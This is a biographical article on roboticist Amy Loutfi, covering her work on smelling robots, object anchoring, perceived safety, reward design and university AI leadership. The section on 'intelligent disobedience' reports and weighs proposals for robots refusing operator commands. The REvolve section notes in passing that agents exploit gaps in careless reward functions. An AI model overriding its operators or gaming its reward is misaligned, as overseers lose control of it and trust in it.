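# Amy Loutfi: from smelling robots to leading Sweden's largest AI research programme

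## Education and doctoral research on robots that smell

Amy Loutfi is a professor of computer science at Örebro University in Sweden. Since January 2025 she has also directed the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a national programme for basic research, doctoral education and faculty recruitment. She began her research career by studying how to give a robot a usable sense of smell.

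### From New Brunswick to Örebro

Loutfi came to Örebro from Canada as an exchange student in 1999, just as the institution there became a university. "Örebro University and I have grown up together", she later told the university in an interview about research careers. After the exchange she finished an engineering degree at the University of New Brunswick. Her final-year report there, *Establishing the link between sensory data and symbolic data* (2000), was already about electronic noses, and the timing suggests that she picked up the subject in Örebro.

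Sources differ on which degree she earned in Canada. WASP, announcing her appointment in November 2024, said she had a master's in engineering, while Örebro University's *Amy Loutfi appointed program director for WASP* described her only as an engineering graduate from Canada. The University of New Brunswick lists her report as undergraduate work for a Bachelor of Science in Engineering. She was publishing with researchers in Örebro by 2001, which left little time for a Canadian master's in between, so the bachelor's degree is better supported.

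She returned to Örebro as a doctoral student and worked at the Centre for Applied Autonomous Sensor Systems (AASS), the university's research centre for robotics and AI. Several people there worked on parts of what became her subject. Silvia Coradeschi, her co-author on most of the early papers, studied how the symbols in a robot's reasoning relate to physical things. Peter Wide wrote with Loutfi and Coradeschi about putting odours into words, and Achim Lilienthal worked on mapping gas with mobile robots. Örebro University's *Amy Loutfi* lists a first joint paper on artificial noses in 2001, an 84-page text on smell signals and symbols in 2003, and her doctoral thesis in 2006. Loutfi has stayed with the centre and heads its MPI Lab.

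### The electronic nose, on a bench and on a robot

An electronic nose, or e-nose, is a set of gas sensors connected to software that recognises an odour from their combined response. Smelling robots of the 2000s mostly carried metal oxide sensors. In these, a heater keeps a small piece of metal oxide at several hundred degrees, and gas reacting at its surface changes its electrical resistance. Many gases have this effect. A single reading is ambiguous because a faint trace of one gas can produce the same voltage as a strong dose of another.

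The thesis *Gas discrimination for mobile robots* describes the remedy, which is to use several sensors with different but partly overlapping sensitivities. Ethanol and acetone then produce different patterns of strong and weak responses across the array. A program trained on labelled examples of both can match a new pattern to the closer one.

On a laboratory bench, this works under controlled conditions. The operator records a baseline in clean air, exposes the sensors until their readings settle, and then lets them recover. For a common type of metal oxide sensor, the cycle takes two to five minutes, according to Loutfi, Coradeschi and colleagues in *Gas Distribution Mapping of Multiple Odour Sources using a Mobile Robot* (2009). A moving robot's sensors, by contrast, are usually open to the surrounding air, and their readings never settle because the gas concentration changes as the robot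 drives. Once the gas has gone, a sensor needs 15 to 70 seconds to recover, so a robot that has crossed a cloud of ethanol keeps registering ethanol further down the corridor.

Turbulence also breaks a plume of gas into drifting patches, and the concentration inside a patch is generally about ten times the average over time. A gas sensor measures only the air that touches its surface, whereas a laser scanner measures distances across a whole room, so one high gas reading is weak evidence of where the source is.

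Sensors also age. *Data Evaluation for an Electronic Nose*, a thesis on this problem, describes how measurements of the same odour a few days apart give different responses. This change, called drift, can make a classifier less accurate even when nothing in the room has changed. Robot builders still use metal oxide sensors because they are cheap, highly sensitive and relatively unaffected by room temperature and humidity.

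It is also hard for a robot to convey a smell to its operator, and better hardware would not change that. An operator can look at a robot's camera image and see roughly what the camera recorded, but an e-nose produces a numerical pattern that means nothing to a person. People also struggle to describe an unfamiliar smell.

### Three problems in one thesis

In her doctoral thesis, *Odour recognition using electronic noses in robotic and intelligent systems* (2006), Loutfi argued that mounting an electronic nose on a robot is only a small part of the job, because the robot's other senses, reasoning and planning also have to take smell into account. She split the work into three problems: turning sensor readings into odour concepts, combining smell with other senses, and deciding where and when to sniff.

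Loutfi's work on odour concepts started from the way people describe an unfamiliar smell through smells they know. In *An introductory concept to ´Human like´ odor descriptions by grounding linguistic symbols*, Loutfi, Coradeschi and Wide (2002) built software that described an unknown odour as a combination of known odour terms. It processed the sensor data with principal component analysis, which compresses many readings into a few summary dimensions; neural networks, which learn to recognise patterns; and fuzzy classification, which lets a sample belong partly to several classes at once. The researchers tried two e-nose designs and found that the techniques worked better in combination than any one of them did alone. They could also use the description to judge the quality of a substance.

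A mixed description like this at least shows the user that a match is partial, whereas an ordinary classifier assigns every sample to one of its trained classes, even samples that belong to none of them. But the description still depends on the odours in the training data. *Cognitive Olfaction*, a completed Örebro University project with Loutfi as its contact and about SEK 1.6 million from the Swedish Research Council, addressed this limit. It aimed to mine texts for what people already know about odours, such as a substance's chemical make-up or the industrial process that releases a gas, and to connect that knowledge automatically to sensor data.

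Combining smell with other senses matters because an e-nose alone cannot show which object a smell comes from. In most earlier work, robots used smell to navigate, following a trail or a plume towards its source. In *Putting olfaction into action* (2004), Loutfi, Coradeschi and colleagues proposed treating smell as a property of an object, like its colour. The robot finds the object with cameras and other sensors, drives up to it, and smells it with the e-nose.

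The group's robot for such tasks, Pippi, had cameras, sonar, touch sensors and an e-nose, together with a planner and software for symbolic reasoning, according to Loutfi and Coradeschi's *Odor Recognition for Intelligent Systems* (2008). The clearest example of how these parts work together is a corridor patrol by a robot with the same senses, described in Coradeschi and Loutfi's *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring* (2008). The robot's vision software detects garbage cans in the corridors and records the colour, size and position of each. When a new can appears, the robot drives over and samples the air beside it.

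At one point in the patrol, two green cans that look alike are in view. The robot's record for one reads, in effect, "garbage can, green, smells of ethanol", while the record for the other doesn't include a smell yet. As the robot moves on, the camera data for both cans keep changing, but the stored smell stays until the next inspection replaces it. Keeping each record tied to the right can is a separate problem called perceptual anchoring, which became a second line of research for Loutfi.

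The robot also had to choose where and when to sniff. A camera works continuously and at a distance, but to sample a smell the robot must drive to the object and wait for the sensors, so sniffing everything would leave little time for other tasks. Loutfi and her co-authors treated the choice as a planning problem. If a user asks for the can that smells of ethanol, the planner first checks the robot's existing records. If two cans fit the description and one has no recorded smell, the planner schedules a visit to that one. Roboticists use the term "active perception" for moving closer to an object to sense it better, and here the planner had to decide how to use the e-nose as well as when and where.

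In 2006 Loutfi and Coradeschi also reported on a robot that patrolled an office over an extended period, collected odour samples from objects and carried out users' requests. During long operation, the sensors drift, and the robot has to learn new odours on the spot and match each smell to the right object. A short trial can miss these problems.

The corridor patrol is a demonstration in which Coradeschi and Loutfi follow one simple scenario scene by scene. They give no success rate, and the vision software was trained only on garbage cans. The patrol is good evidence that the components can work together in one machine, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in a busier building. Loutfi also tested the ideas on other platforms, including an e-nose in a network of distributed sensors and a visual interface for people.

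### Mapping two gases in one building

Loutfi ran a later experiment with Coradeschi, Lilienthal and Javier Gonzalez of the University of Malaga, published in *Robotica* in 2009, three years after her doctorate. The robot had to find where in a building each of two gases was, rather than identify the smell of a given object as the patrol robot had done. It was a service robot called Sancho, intended to work as a host at conferences and fairs. It carried two e-noses about 11 centimetres above the floor, each with four metal oxide sensors and a fan that drew air past them.

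The result was a gas distribution map, which divides a place into a grid and shows the estimated average relative concentration of a gas in each cell. Lilienthal and Tom Duckett had introduced the mapping method in 2003 for a single odour source and sensors of one type. The new step was to recognise the odour first, then draw a separate map for each gas.

The sensors on a moving robot did not give settled readings, so the team recognised odours from transients, the stretches of signal in which a sensor is still reacting to a change. The software cuts the signal into transients wherever the response changes by more than a threshold, and stores the robot's position and heading for each one. It subtracts the first reading in a transient from every reading in it, which removes the starting level and leaves the shape of the change.

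The shape of the transient matters because sensors absorb different gases at different rates. To capture it, the team applied a discrete wavelet transform, which passes the signal through two filters, one for fast changes and one for slow ones. The transform keeps the fast filter's output as a set of numbers. It halves the length of the slow filter's output and passes it through both filters again, repeating this for several rounds. The resulting numbers describe the transient at several time scales. Principal component analysis condenses them, and a support vector machine, a classifier that learns boundaries between groups of examples, identifies the gas.

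For training, the team held the e-nose about 20 centimetres from ethanol, acetone or plain air for 20 to 30 seconds at a time and collected roughly 50 transients of each. The overall classification error was 7.5%. The classifier made no mistakes on ethanol or air, but it misclassified 12 of the 66 acetone samples (18%) as ethanol. Loutfi and colleagues thought the most likely cause was that acetone, at certain concentrations, produces a transient much like ethanol's.

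With a gas label on each stretch of signal, the software builds one map per gas. It first rescales the readings of each sensor to run from 0 to 1. Every reading then contributes to the cells around the place where the robot took it, with a weight that falls off with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve and drops to zero beyond a cutoff radius. The value of a cell is the weighted average

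c = Σ(w·r) / Σw

where r is a rescaled reading and w its weight for that cell. If the weights add up to too little, the cell stays blank.

In an invented example, the robot takes a reading of 0.9 at 10 centimetres from the centre of a cell and another of 0.2 at 40 centimetres. If the curve has a width of 25 centimetres, the value the team used indoors, the weights are 0.92 and 0.28, ignoring a constant that cancels in the division. The cell gets (0.92 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2) / (0.92 + 0.28), which is about 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a plain average. A wider curve fills the map with fewer measurements but blurs the detail.

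For such a map to be meaningful, the gas must have some stable structure over time, as it often does in closed rooms with no ventilation or people. Sensor lag smears the map along the direction of travel, so the robot should also pass through the same points from opposite directions to average out the effect.

In the first test, Sancho swept a 3-by-4-metre room that had either ethanol or acetone near the centre. Sometimes the robot drove itself and sometimes a person steered it with a joystick. It moved slowly to avoid stirring the air, and one sweep took 30 to 40 minutes. Over 31 trials, the classifier's average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, depending on the gas and the set of trials. The highest point on the map was on average 6 to 10 centimetres from the source. These results are good, but the test was easy because the classifier had only two gases to choose between, and guessing would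 have been right about half the time.

The second test took place in connected corridors at the University of Malaga, one of them about 20 metres long and partly outdoors. Both gases were present at once, far apart, and a person guided the robot. The ethanol map peaked 5.6 centimetres from the ethanol, which was indoors. The acetone map peaked 48.2 centimetres from the acetone, which was in the partly outdoor corridor, and the team attributed the difference to moving air. Accuracy fell from 100% for both gases within 20 centimetres of a source to 86.5% for ethanol and 93.2% for acetone at 2.5 to 3.5 metres.

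For comparison, the team redrew the corridor map without the recognition step. Acetone dominated the new map and ethanol barely appeared, because the sensors react more strongly to acetone. This is the experiment's best evidence for separating the gases first, although it comes from one map of one building.

Loutfi and her co-authors acknowledged that their classifier, trained on pure ethanol and pure acetone, would need further training on mixtures before it could handle both in the same air. In their experiments, they had placed the sources far apart to keep the gases from mixing. They also had no independent measurement of where the gas really was. They scored each map by the distance from its peak to the source, but conceded that air currents can carry the true peak away from the source. A large distance may therefore reflect either a bad map or a good map of displaced gas. They suggested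 wind measurements, or several robots using different methods, as a check. *Combining Non Selective Gas Sensors on a Mobile Robot* (2014) later addressed two simultaneous sources, with six trials in which ethanol and propanol were released together in one closed room.

Loutfi's work with e-noses shifted partly away from robots. Her publications after 2009 include papers on identifying bacteria in blood samples and detecting spoiled meat. In these tasks the sample stays still, which largely avoids the problems of moving air.

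The old obstacles to giving robots a sense of smell have shrunk but remain. Dennler, in *We built a tiny electronic nose that can beat a mouse* (2024), describes a compact e-nose that identifies odours within milliseconds. France, Daescu and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Ghosts*, flew a small drone to an ethanol source in an indoor space of more than 200 square metres, without a gas map or positioning beacons. They still list drift and slow sampling as faults of current sensors, and say few robots can navigate by smell. Researchers have also rarely measured whether a chemical sensor survives its landing when a drone drops it, according to *Field Deployment Strategies for UAV-Based Chemical Sensors* (2026).

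## Research on perception and human-robot interaction

After her doctorate, Loutfi widened her research from smell to machine perception in general, which uses AI methods such as machine learning to interpret data from any kind of sensor. According to Örebro University, she also went deeper into human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots communicate, cooperate and affect each other. Some of the robots in that work are fully autonomous, and others have a remote human driver.

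### The Machine Perception and Interaction Lab

Loutfi combines both interests in the Machine Perception and Interaction Lab (MPI Lab), which she heads at AASS. Its members apply related methods to very different data. Längkvist led work on finding ureteral stones in CT scans, Alirezaie on explaining a program's errors in reading satellite images, and Kalidindi on predicting temperatures in residential buildings.

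Many of the lab's papers began as doctoral students' projects, and Loutfi is usually a co-author rather than the first author. The papers are better evidence of her group's work than of her own contribution to any one experiment.

### Objects that disappear and come back

Perceptual anchoring is the task of creating and maintaining the link between a symbol, such as "apple-1", and the sensor data from the physical object. The smelling robot of Loutfi's doctoral years had to keep each stored odour linked to the right garbage can. The same problem arises whenever a robot loses sight of an object. Suppose a robot sees an apple on a table and records it as "apple-1". A hand then covers the apple, slides it across the table and lifts away. The robot now sees something round and red in a new place and has to work out whether it is apple-1 or a second apple.

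Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti first defined the problem in 2000. In *Maintaining Coherent Perceptual Information Using Anchoring*, Loutfi, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2005) described a system that could start from either a sensor observation or a symbolic description supplied in advance, and tried it on a mobile robot. When the system starts from an observation, it "re-acquires" the matching stored record, or anchor, and updates it with the latest data, or "acquires" a new anchor if none matches.

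The system depends on matching new objects to stored ones. Earlier systems mostly compared symbols, so two quite different reds could both count as "red". *Semantic Relational Object Tracking* (Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues, 2019; published in a journal in 2020) describes a system that compares the measurements themselves. A depth camera picks out the objects on a table, and a neural network assigns each one to one of 101 household categories. The software then compares the new object with a stored one on category, colour, position, size and time since the last sighting, scoring each from 0 to 1.

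The position score is e^(−d), where d is the distance between the old and new positions. An apple that reappears in the same place scores 1. If d is in metres, one that reappears half a metre away scores about 0.61. For size, the software adds up the smaller of each pair of dimensions and divides by the sum of the larger ones. A box of 8 × 8 × 8 centimetres and another of 8 × 8 × 6 score 22/24, or 0.92.

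The team had no obvious rule for combining the five scores into a yes or no, so they learned one from human judgements. An annotator looked at each new object and chose the stored object it matched, if there was one. This produced 5,400 labelled comparisons, and the team used 70% of them for training. The best of four classifiers agreed with the annotator on 96.4% of the rest. But the team had split the comparisons at random, so the training and test examples came from the same recording sessions, and the result does not show how well the matching would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

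Even good matching fails when an object moves while it is out of sight. To handle this, Persson and colleagues added a second program that reasons about probabilities. When the hand covers the apple, the program infers that the apple is underneath and represents its possible positions as a cloud of points that moves with the hand. It sends the average of the points to the anchoring system as the apple's current position. In the team's demonstration, the anchoring system alone lost apple-1 under the hand and labelled it "apple-3" when it reappeared. With the reasoning program running, the apple kept its original label. The combined system also played the shell game in near real time on a laptop, tracking a small block under one of three identical larger blocks while a person shuffled them.

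The evidence for this tracking is a handful of filmed scenarios, with no success rate over repeated trials. The system's makers also acknowledged two limits. They had written the relations between objects by hand, such as the rule that one object can hide and carry another. The anchoring system could accept only a single best position for a hidden object. If a ball might be under either of two cups, averaging the two positions would place it on the bare table between them.

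Zuidberg Dos Martires led the follow-up, *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring* (2020), which addressed both limits. The new system could keep several possible positions for a hidden object, and it used learned rules instead of handwritten ones. The evaluation again used staged scenarios, so it is unclear how well anchoring would work over days in a cluttered home.

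### Robots and sensors in older people's homes

Loutfi's group had been working on technology for the home well before that. ExCITE (Enabling Social Interaction Through Embodiment) was a project on robotic telepresence, in which a relative or carer drives a wheeled robot with a screen around an older person's home and uses it to talk to them. A review led by Orlandini covers 42 months of work on the project. GiraffPlus connected the same kind of robot to a network of sensors in the home.

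Annica Kristoffersson led much of the group's work on telepresence, in which people make video calls through a robot. She studied the quality of the interaction for both the driver and the older person, whose experiences may differ. She also examined what health professionals thought of the technology.

Loutfi and Neziha Akalin later studied what would make people feel safe with a robot carer. In one study, 124 people watched videos of four scenes with an eldercare robot, and 27 of them left comments. *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), by Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, summarises those comments. The commenters liked scenes in which the person took the initiative and the robot stayed passive. They expected to feel safer with a robot that looked for a lost object than with one that reminded them about an important medicine. The commenters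 were a self-selected minority who had watched the robot on video, and living with one could change their views.

### Feeling safe and being safe

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near a robot, rather than how likely the robot is to cause injury. *Evaluating the Sense of Safety and Security in Human–Robot Interaction* (2019), a chapter on older people by Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, distinguished safety, which it tied to a perceived threat of physical harm, from the broader idea of security. They then ran a laboratory experiment that deliberately made people feel less safe.

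For *Do you feel safe with your robot?* (2021), Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi recruited 27 people aged 20 to 37, mostly university students from non-technical subjects. Eighteen had never seen a real robot. Each sat alone in a room and played a quiz against Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, while an experimenter behind one-way glass secretly handled its speech recognition. The game began normally, but Pepper then misbehaved in four ways. The participants filled in questionnaires after each round.

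| Round | What Pepper did | Perceived safety (1–5) | Trust (0–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Asked easy questions and gave neutral feedback | 3.70 | 85.6 |
| Discomfort | Gave grudging feedback, even on correct answers | 3.34 | 69.8 |
| Unpredictability | Announced an error, "slept" for 30 seconds, then approached with an alarm sounding | 3.54 | 74.0 |
| Loss of control | Came within 0.6 metres, set arithmetic problems and demanded an answer every 1.5 seconds | 2.97 | 68.0 |
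| Distrust | Stopped responding and marked correct answers wrong | 2.90 | 43.0 |

Only the last two rounds lowered perceived safety significantly below the baseline. People felt least safe when the robot marked the quiz incorrectly, although these mistakes could not have injured anyone. Ratings barely changed when the robot rolled towards a seated person with an alarm sounding, which seemed the most physically threatening behaviour in the experiment. Akalin and colleagues suggest that people tolerated this because it was short and did not disrupt the quiz.

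These ratings did not differ significantly between the 14 participants who met the unpredictable and faulty robot late in the game and the 13 who met it early. Men reported feeling safer than women on average (3.67 against 3.06), and people who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings, felt less safe.

Perceived safety correlated with comfort (0.78), sense of control (0.72) and trust (0.67). Part of this correlation comes from overlap between the questionnaires, because the perceived-safety form included questions about how comfortable and in control people felt and whether the robot seemed reliable. The drop in safety ratings between rounds is stronger evidence, because the robot's behaviour changed while the form stayed the same.

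The team also tried to predict from physical signals whether a person felt more or less safe than their own average. Facial expressions in the videos gave 57% accuracy at best. A wristband that recorded skin conductance and the intervals between heartbeats gave 79%, but the team had to discard data from 11 of the 27 participants because the signals were poor. Every sample from a round carried the same "high" or "low" label, and samples taken seconds apart shared much of the same signal, so the classifier could have scored well by recognising a particular person in a particular round. The study reports no test of the classifier on new people, although a useful robot would have to read people it had never met.

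The participants knew that help was close by, and several said this made them comfortable. But their comments showed, as the questionnaires had not, that most could not tell whether Pepper had failed or their own English was at fault. One pressed the wristband button seven times, hoping to fix the robot.

From this the researchers drew a further factor, transparency, meaning that a person can see what a robot is doing and why. The 2023 taxonomy, with Akalin again as first author, pairs it with predictability and lists six main factors:

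- the context of use, including the robot's task and its competence at it
- comfort
- experience and familiarity with robots
- predictability and transparency
- sense of control
- trust

Physical safety depends on things like speed, force and whether the robot stops in time, but people nearby can't see most of these and judge by what they can observe. Someone working beside a fast arm with a sharp tool may be under constant stress even if the control system reliably prevents contact. Conversely, a friendly, familiar robot may feel safe even after an intruder has taken control of it over the internet. Akalin and colleagues therefore treat cyber security as a third part of robot safety, alongside physical and perceived safety. They don't rank the six factors or claim to know which robot features cause which feelings, and they call for experiments to find out.

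### When the human makes the mistake

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance and can be the one at fault, unlike in the Pepper experiment, where the robot was at fault. Somasundaram, Kiselev and Loutfi (2023) proposed in *Intelligent Disobedience* that a robot should sometimes decline a command to prevent a failure that its operator would otherwise cause. They based the idea on guide dogs, which refuse to step into traffic even when their owners tell them to go.

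An operator steering a telepresence robot through a narrow camera view may order it towards a staircase that only the robot's sensors have detected. A robot that can disobey would stop instead of falling and, ideally, explain why. But the operator may also know something the robot doesn't, for example that the "obstacle" ahead is a curtain. Each wrong refusal is a new failure, so the method is only as good as the robot's judgement about when the human is mistaken. A four-page conference paper can propose the approach, but showing how often a robot refuses correctly would require trials with many operators.

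Intelligent disobedience could also make operators feel less safe, while making the robot physically safer. In the quiz experiment, people felt less safe when the robot took control away from them, and a robot that refuses a command does the same. In two workshop papers of the same year, Somasundaram, Harrison, Kiselev and Loutfi studied such failures from the human side, including the operator's experience.

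The idea also has supporters outside Örebro. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that most cooperative AI systems remain rigidly obedient even when this is unsafe, and sets out a scale of agency levels for AI teammates. The paper supports the principle but does not settle when a remotely driven robot should refuse a command.

Harrison, Somasundaram and Loutfi took a wider view of failure in "The Imperfectly Relatable Robot", a chapter in *How the robot made me feel*, an essay collection edited by Johnson (2025). The collection is about what people feel when they meet a robot, rather than whether robots have emotions. The subtitle refers to failures in "human-robot relations", so the chapter covers what goes wrong between a person and a machine as well as faults inside the machine. It grew from the same interests as a 2023 workshop also called "The Imperfectly Relatable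 Robot", which Harrison and Loutfi organised with researchers from several disciplines. An interdisciplinary essay can change which questions engineers ask, but they still need to measure whether a robot designed on its advice works better.

### Letting people choose the reward

Human judgement has a more constructive part in *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), a method for training robots and other agents in simulation. The paper, with Loutfi as fourth of five authors, was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It addresses the difficulty of writing a reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour in reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by trial and error. Most drivers recognise good driving but could not write it down as a formula, and an agent will exploit any gap in a careless one.

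REvolve divides the work between a language model, which writes the formulas, and people, who judge the behaviour that results. It runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the available measurements, such as speed, and writes 16 reward functions as short Python programs. Each adds up several components, for example one for smooth steering and another for avoiding collisions.
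2. The system trains a separate agent on each reward function.
3. People watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better behaviour. They also tick boxes for what was good or needs work. Ten evaluators judge 20 pairs each per round.
4. The Elo system, familiar from chess, turns these choices into scores.
5. The system picks high-scoring reward functions as "parents", with some randomness. GPT-4 then either changes one component of a single parent or combines the best components of two, using the evaluators' comments as guidance.
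6. The new functions go through training and judging in turn. Each survives if it scores at least the average of the group it joins. The cycle runs for seven generations.

In the Elo system every candidate starts at 1500. The expected result for A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the current scores. After each comparison, A's score changes by 32 × (result − E), with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A candidate on 1600 that beats one on 1400 had an expected result of 0.76, so it gains only about 8 points. If the weaker candidate wins, it gains about 24.

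The team mainly compared REvolve with Eureka, an earlier method that also has a language model write reward functions but keeps only the best one from each round. REvolve maintains 13 separate groups of candidates and occasionally moves functions between them, so a mediocre function with one good component can still contribute that component later. The team also compared both methods with reward functions written by experts, and with "Auto" versions in which a handwritten scoring formula replaced the human judges.

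There were three simulated tasks: driving a car through a neighbourhood, making a humanoid run without falling, and opening a door with a five-fingered hand. A fresh set of evaluators compared the best agent from each method, with these Elo scores:

| Method | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
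| Eureka | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve came first among the automated methods on every task, but by modest margins. Its Elo lead over Eureka implies that evaluators would prefer it about 61% of the time in driving and 54% in running. Human feedback improved both methods' results, even on the handwritten formula that the Auto versions directly optimised. This suggests that the evaluators' comments gave GPT-4 useful information and did not merely reward agents for looking good.

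The driving agent did worse in heavier traffic. Hazra and colleagues used the best reward function to train new agents in two unfamiliar settings. In the setting with many moving cars, the REvolve agent lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000 before the run ended, compared with 99 for Eureka and 71 for the expert-written reward. The human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suspect that the agent's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, which no reward function could fix.

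The near tie with the human driver in the main comparison reflects how good the driving looked to evaluators, who voted after seeing half-minute clips in which a rare but serious error may never appear. Akalin's experiments had shown that such impressions can differ greatly from physical risk.

The results also rest on only two repetitions with different random seeds, because one generation of driving agents took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. The study was done entirely in simulation. Hazra and colleagues name real-world use as the main open question and propose training in simulation, then transferring the result to a physical machine, as other researchers had done with Eureka for a four-legged robot's balance.

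## Leading AI at Örebro University

While her group was publishing on anchoring and telepresence robots, Loutfi became a docent, a Swedish academic rank below professor, at Örebro University in 2011 and professor of information technology there in 2015, at the age of 37. The university presented her among its new professors of 2016 but dated her professorship to 2015.

Later sources call her a professor of computer science. A 2021 speaker biography, Ingenuity Labs' *RAIS2021 Keynote Speaker*, still uses the older title, but the slides for her Oslo talk, *AI, Swedish Perspectives and its Ecosystem* (Loutfi, 2023), use the newer one, so her title probably changed between the two talks.

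In the 2016 presentation, she described her research as going "from numbers to words" by turning sensor readings into information that means something to people. She saw robotics as the next big step after computers and the internet. She thought people could imagine various uses for robots but had no real idea where the development would lead.

By 2018 Loutfi headed AASS, which had about 50 researchers. She later told Örebro University that she had stayed because the university was changing and she could take part. She said researchers there could largely shape their own roles because the system was "not saturated". She added that it might be the wrong place for anyone interested only in titles.

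### A post for the whole university

In September 2019 Loutfi became pro-vice-chancellor for AI, a senior post under the vice-chancellor, Johan Schnürer. Örebro University's announcement, *Set to impact all of society*, lists her two main tasks: finding ways to include AI in courses and degree programmes that people don't usually think of as technical, and looking for joint projects with companies and public bodies. Loutfi said she would focus on how she could work for "the whole university and other disciplines". The post would also let her concentrate on strategy and represent the university to its partners.

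The university already had projects to build on. Researchers were studying how older people and robots interact in a test apartment, and trying out robots that might make industrial work simpler and safer. Others were making exact digital copies of buildings in Örebro, in which construction errors are visible on screen. According to Örebro University's *News*, the Knowledge Foundation, a Swedish research funder, was also backing a four-year project to train professionals in AI, with a budget of SEK 22 million.

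Schnürer said that AI would affect the university's courses and people's working lives. Industry, the public sector and academia all had to keep up, he said, or Sweden would "fall desperately behind".

Loutfi had been calmer about the same question a year earlier, at a debate in Stockholm that Örebro University described in *Örebro has become one of the hubs in Sweden for AI*. She was on the panel with Marcus Wallenberg, chairman of the bank SEB and the defence company Saab, and Mikael Damberg, the minister for enterprise and innovation. Wallenberg worried that Sweden was losing ground. Loutfi replied that it was not really fair to compare Sweden with the United States or China. She argued that a country that isn't leading can learn from the leaders' mistakes, and that Sweden had a good chance of catching up and finding its own niches.

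Schnürer and Loutfi both wanted knowledge of AI to spread, but his argument favours speed, while hers allows time to see which uses work elsewhere. Her argument also has a weakness, because a country can only learn from others' mistakes if enough of its people understand the technology to recognise them. The need for such people is a better reason for her post than the fear of coming last.

It is hard to tell how far AI reached into the non-technical degree programmes, because the university's news from these years is mostly about events, research projects and courses for professionals, and doesn't include a count of programmes that added AI. Events can start collaborations, but they don't show whether the curriculum changed. At one event, Music Tech Fest in 2019, some 70 musicians, AI researchers and students spent a weekend creating things with AI and music, and Loutfi praised their "creativity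 and openness".

### The AI Impact Lab

The collaboration half of the job involved the AI Impact Lab, planned as a meeting place on campus where companies and public bodies could learn about AI and get help from the university's researchers. The lab's start-up budget was SEK 2.5 million, according to Örebro University's *University and Region Örebro investing strategically in AI*. Region Örebro County, the regional authority that also runs the area's healthcare, paid SEK 1.5 million and the university paid SEK 1 million.

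Loutfi wanted the lab to give public bodies and small and medium-sized companies access to the university's expertise, especially those that "perhaps need AI the most" but lack the resources to develop solutions themselves. She also wanted students of any subject to work with AI through challenges set for them at the lab. Irén Lejegren, the politician who chaired the region's growth committee, focused on competitiveness and attracting companies to Örebro.

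The two partners launched the lab in early summer 2019 and planned to start work on campus that autumn. By October, AI Innovation of Sweden (2019), a national network set up that February to speed up the practical use of AI, had announced that the lab would host its new Örebro node, one of five regional hubs in the country. Partners in the network share data, knowledge and project resources. Loutfi said the lab would now secure commitments from the university's industrial partners.

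The node was to work on health, among other things. In Örebro University's *Örebro to be AI node in national innovation initiative for applied AI*, Andreas Svahn, who chaired the regional executive board, said he hoped the region's healthcare would use AI to support decisions about care and to help with budgets, accounts and administration. The agreement itself did not deliver any of these uses.

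Komet, a government committee on technological innovation and ethics, visited the lab in December 2019. In autumn 2020 the lab joined Visual Lift, a two-year project led from Linköping University to help small and medium-sized firms with visualisation technology. In April 2021, Örebro University used its *News and events* to invite industrial companies to test such technology through the lab. The equipment included Microsoft's HoloLens 2, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view of the room.

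The lab also outlasted its start-up phase. Örebro University's *AI-relaterade nyheter* (AI-related news) reports a visit by about 80 of the region's administrative and management staff, who learned about the lab as one of the university's platforms for collaboration. The item is undated, but it appears beside one about generative AI after ChatGPT, so it dates from late 2022 at the earliest. The region later put SEK 4.5 million into another initiative, AI.ALL, meant to connect research with society at large. It is unclear whether AI.ALL grew out of the lab.

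The lab opened, joined the national network and gave firms equipment to try. Loutfi had a more demanding aim, which was for organisations without resources to use AI in their work. The university's news items don't give the number of firms or public bodies that did so, and visits and demonstrations are weak evidence of such use.

### Innovation, and the move to ARC

In March 2021 Loutfi also became pro-vice-chancellor for innovation. The university's innovation work, which meant getting research results into use, had grown fast enough to need someone to coordinate it. Loutfi said that being innovative is part of being an academic, and she thought it was the right moment for the university to take a bigger step.

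Loutfi was still a pro-vice-chancellor on 12 November 2024, when WASP's choice of her as its next director became public. Both Örebro University and Linköping University (2024) called her pro-vice-chancellor for AI that day, without mentioning innovation. Either she had handed over responsibility for innovation or the announcements shortened her title. Linköping University listed the Örebro post among the positions she would combine with WASP, so she evidently did not plan to leave it immediately.

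In December 2025, Loutfi's staff profile at Örebro University no longer mentioned her post as pro-vice-chancellor. It listed her as a professor in both Örebro and Linköping and as leader of Örebro's AI, Robotics and Cybersecurity Center (ARC). She had probably stepped down as pro-vice-chancellor in the 13 months after the WASP announcement, but the profile may simply omit the post, and the exact date is unknown.

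ARC covers research, lifelong learning, collaboration and infrastructure, so its remit includes much of what Loutfi did as pro-vice-chancellor. AASS continued after ARC was set up, and a colleague's slides from May 2025 still list it as a researcher's affiliation.

### The guitar, the car and the hype

Loutfi's roles made her a public voice on AI. Addher, a technology network, gave her its "Visionary" award in Örebro, noting that people listen when she talks.

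Her best-known comparison comes from *My goal is for more of us to use AI*, an Örebro University profile from about 2019. She wanted more people to be as inventive with AI as Jimi Hendrix was with his guitar, which the profile presents as an answer to whether AI is difficult. Hendrix drew new sounds from an instrument that other people had made, and the comparison suggests that musicians, teachers and lawyers could do something original with AI without knowing how to program it.

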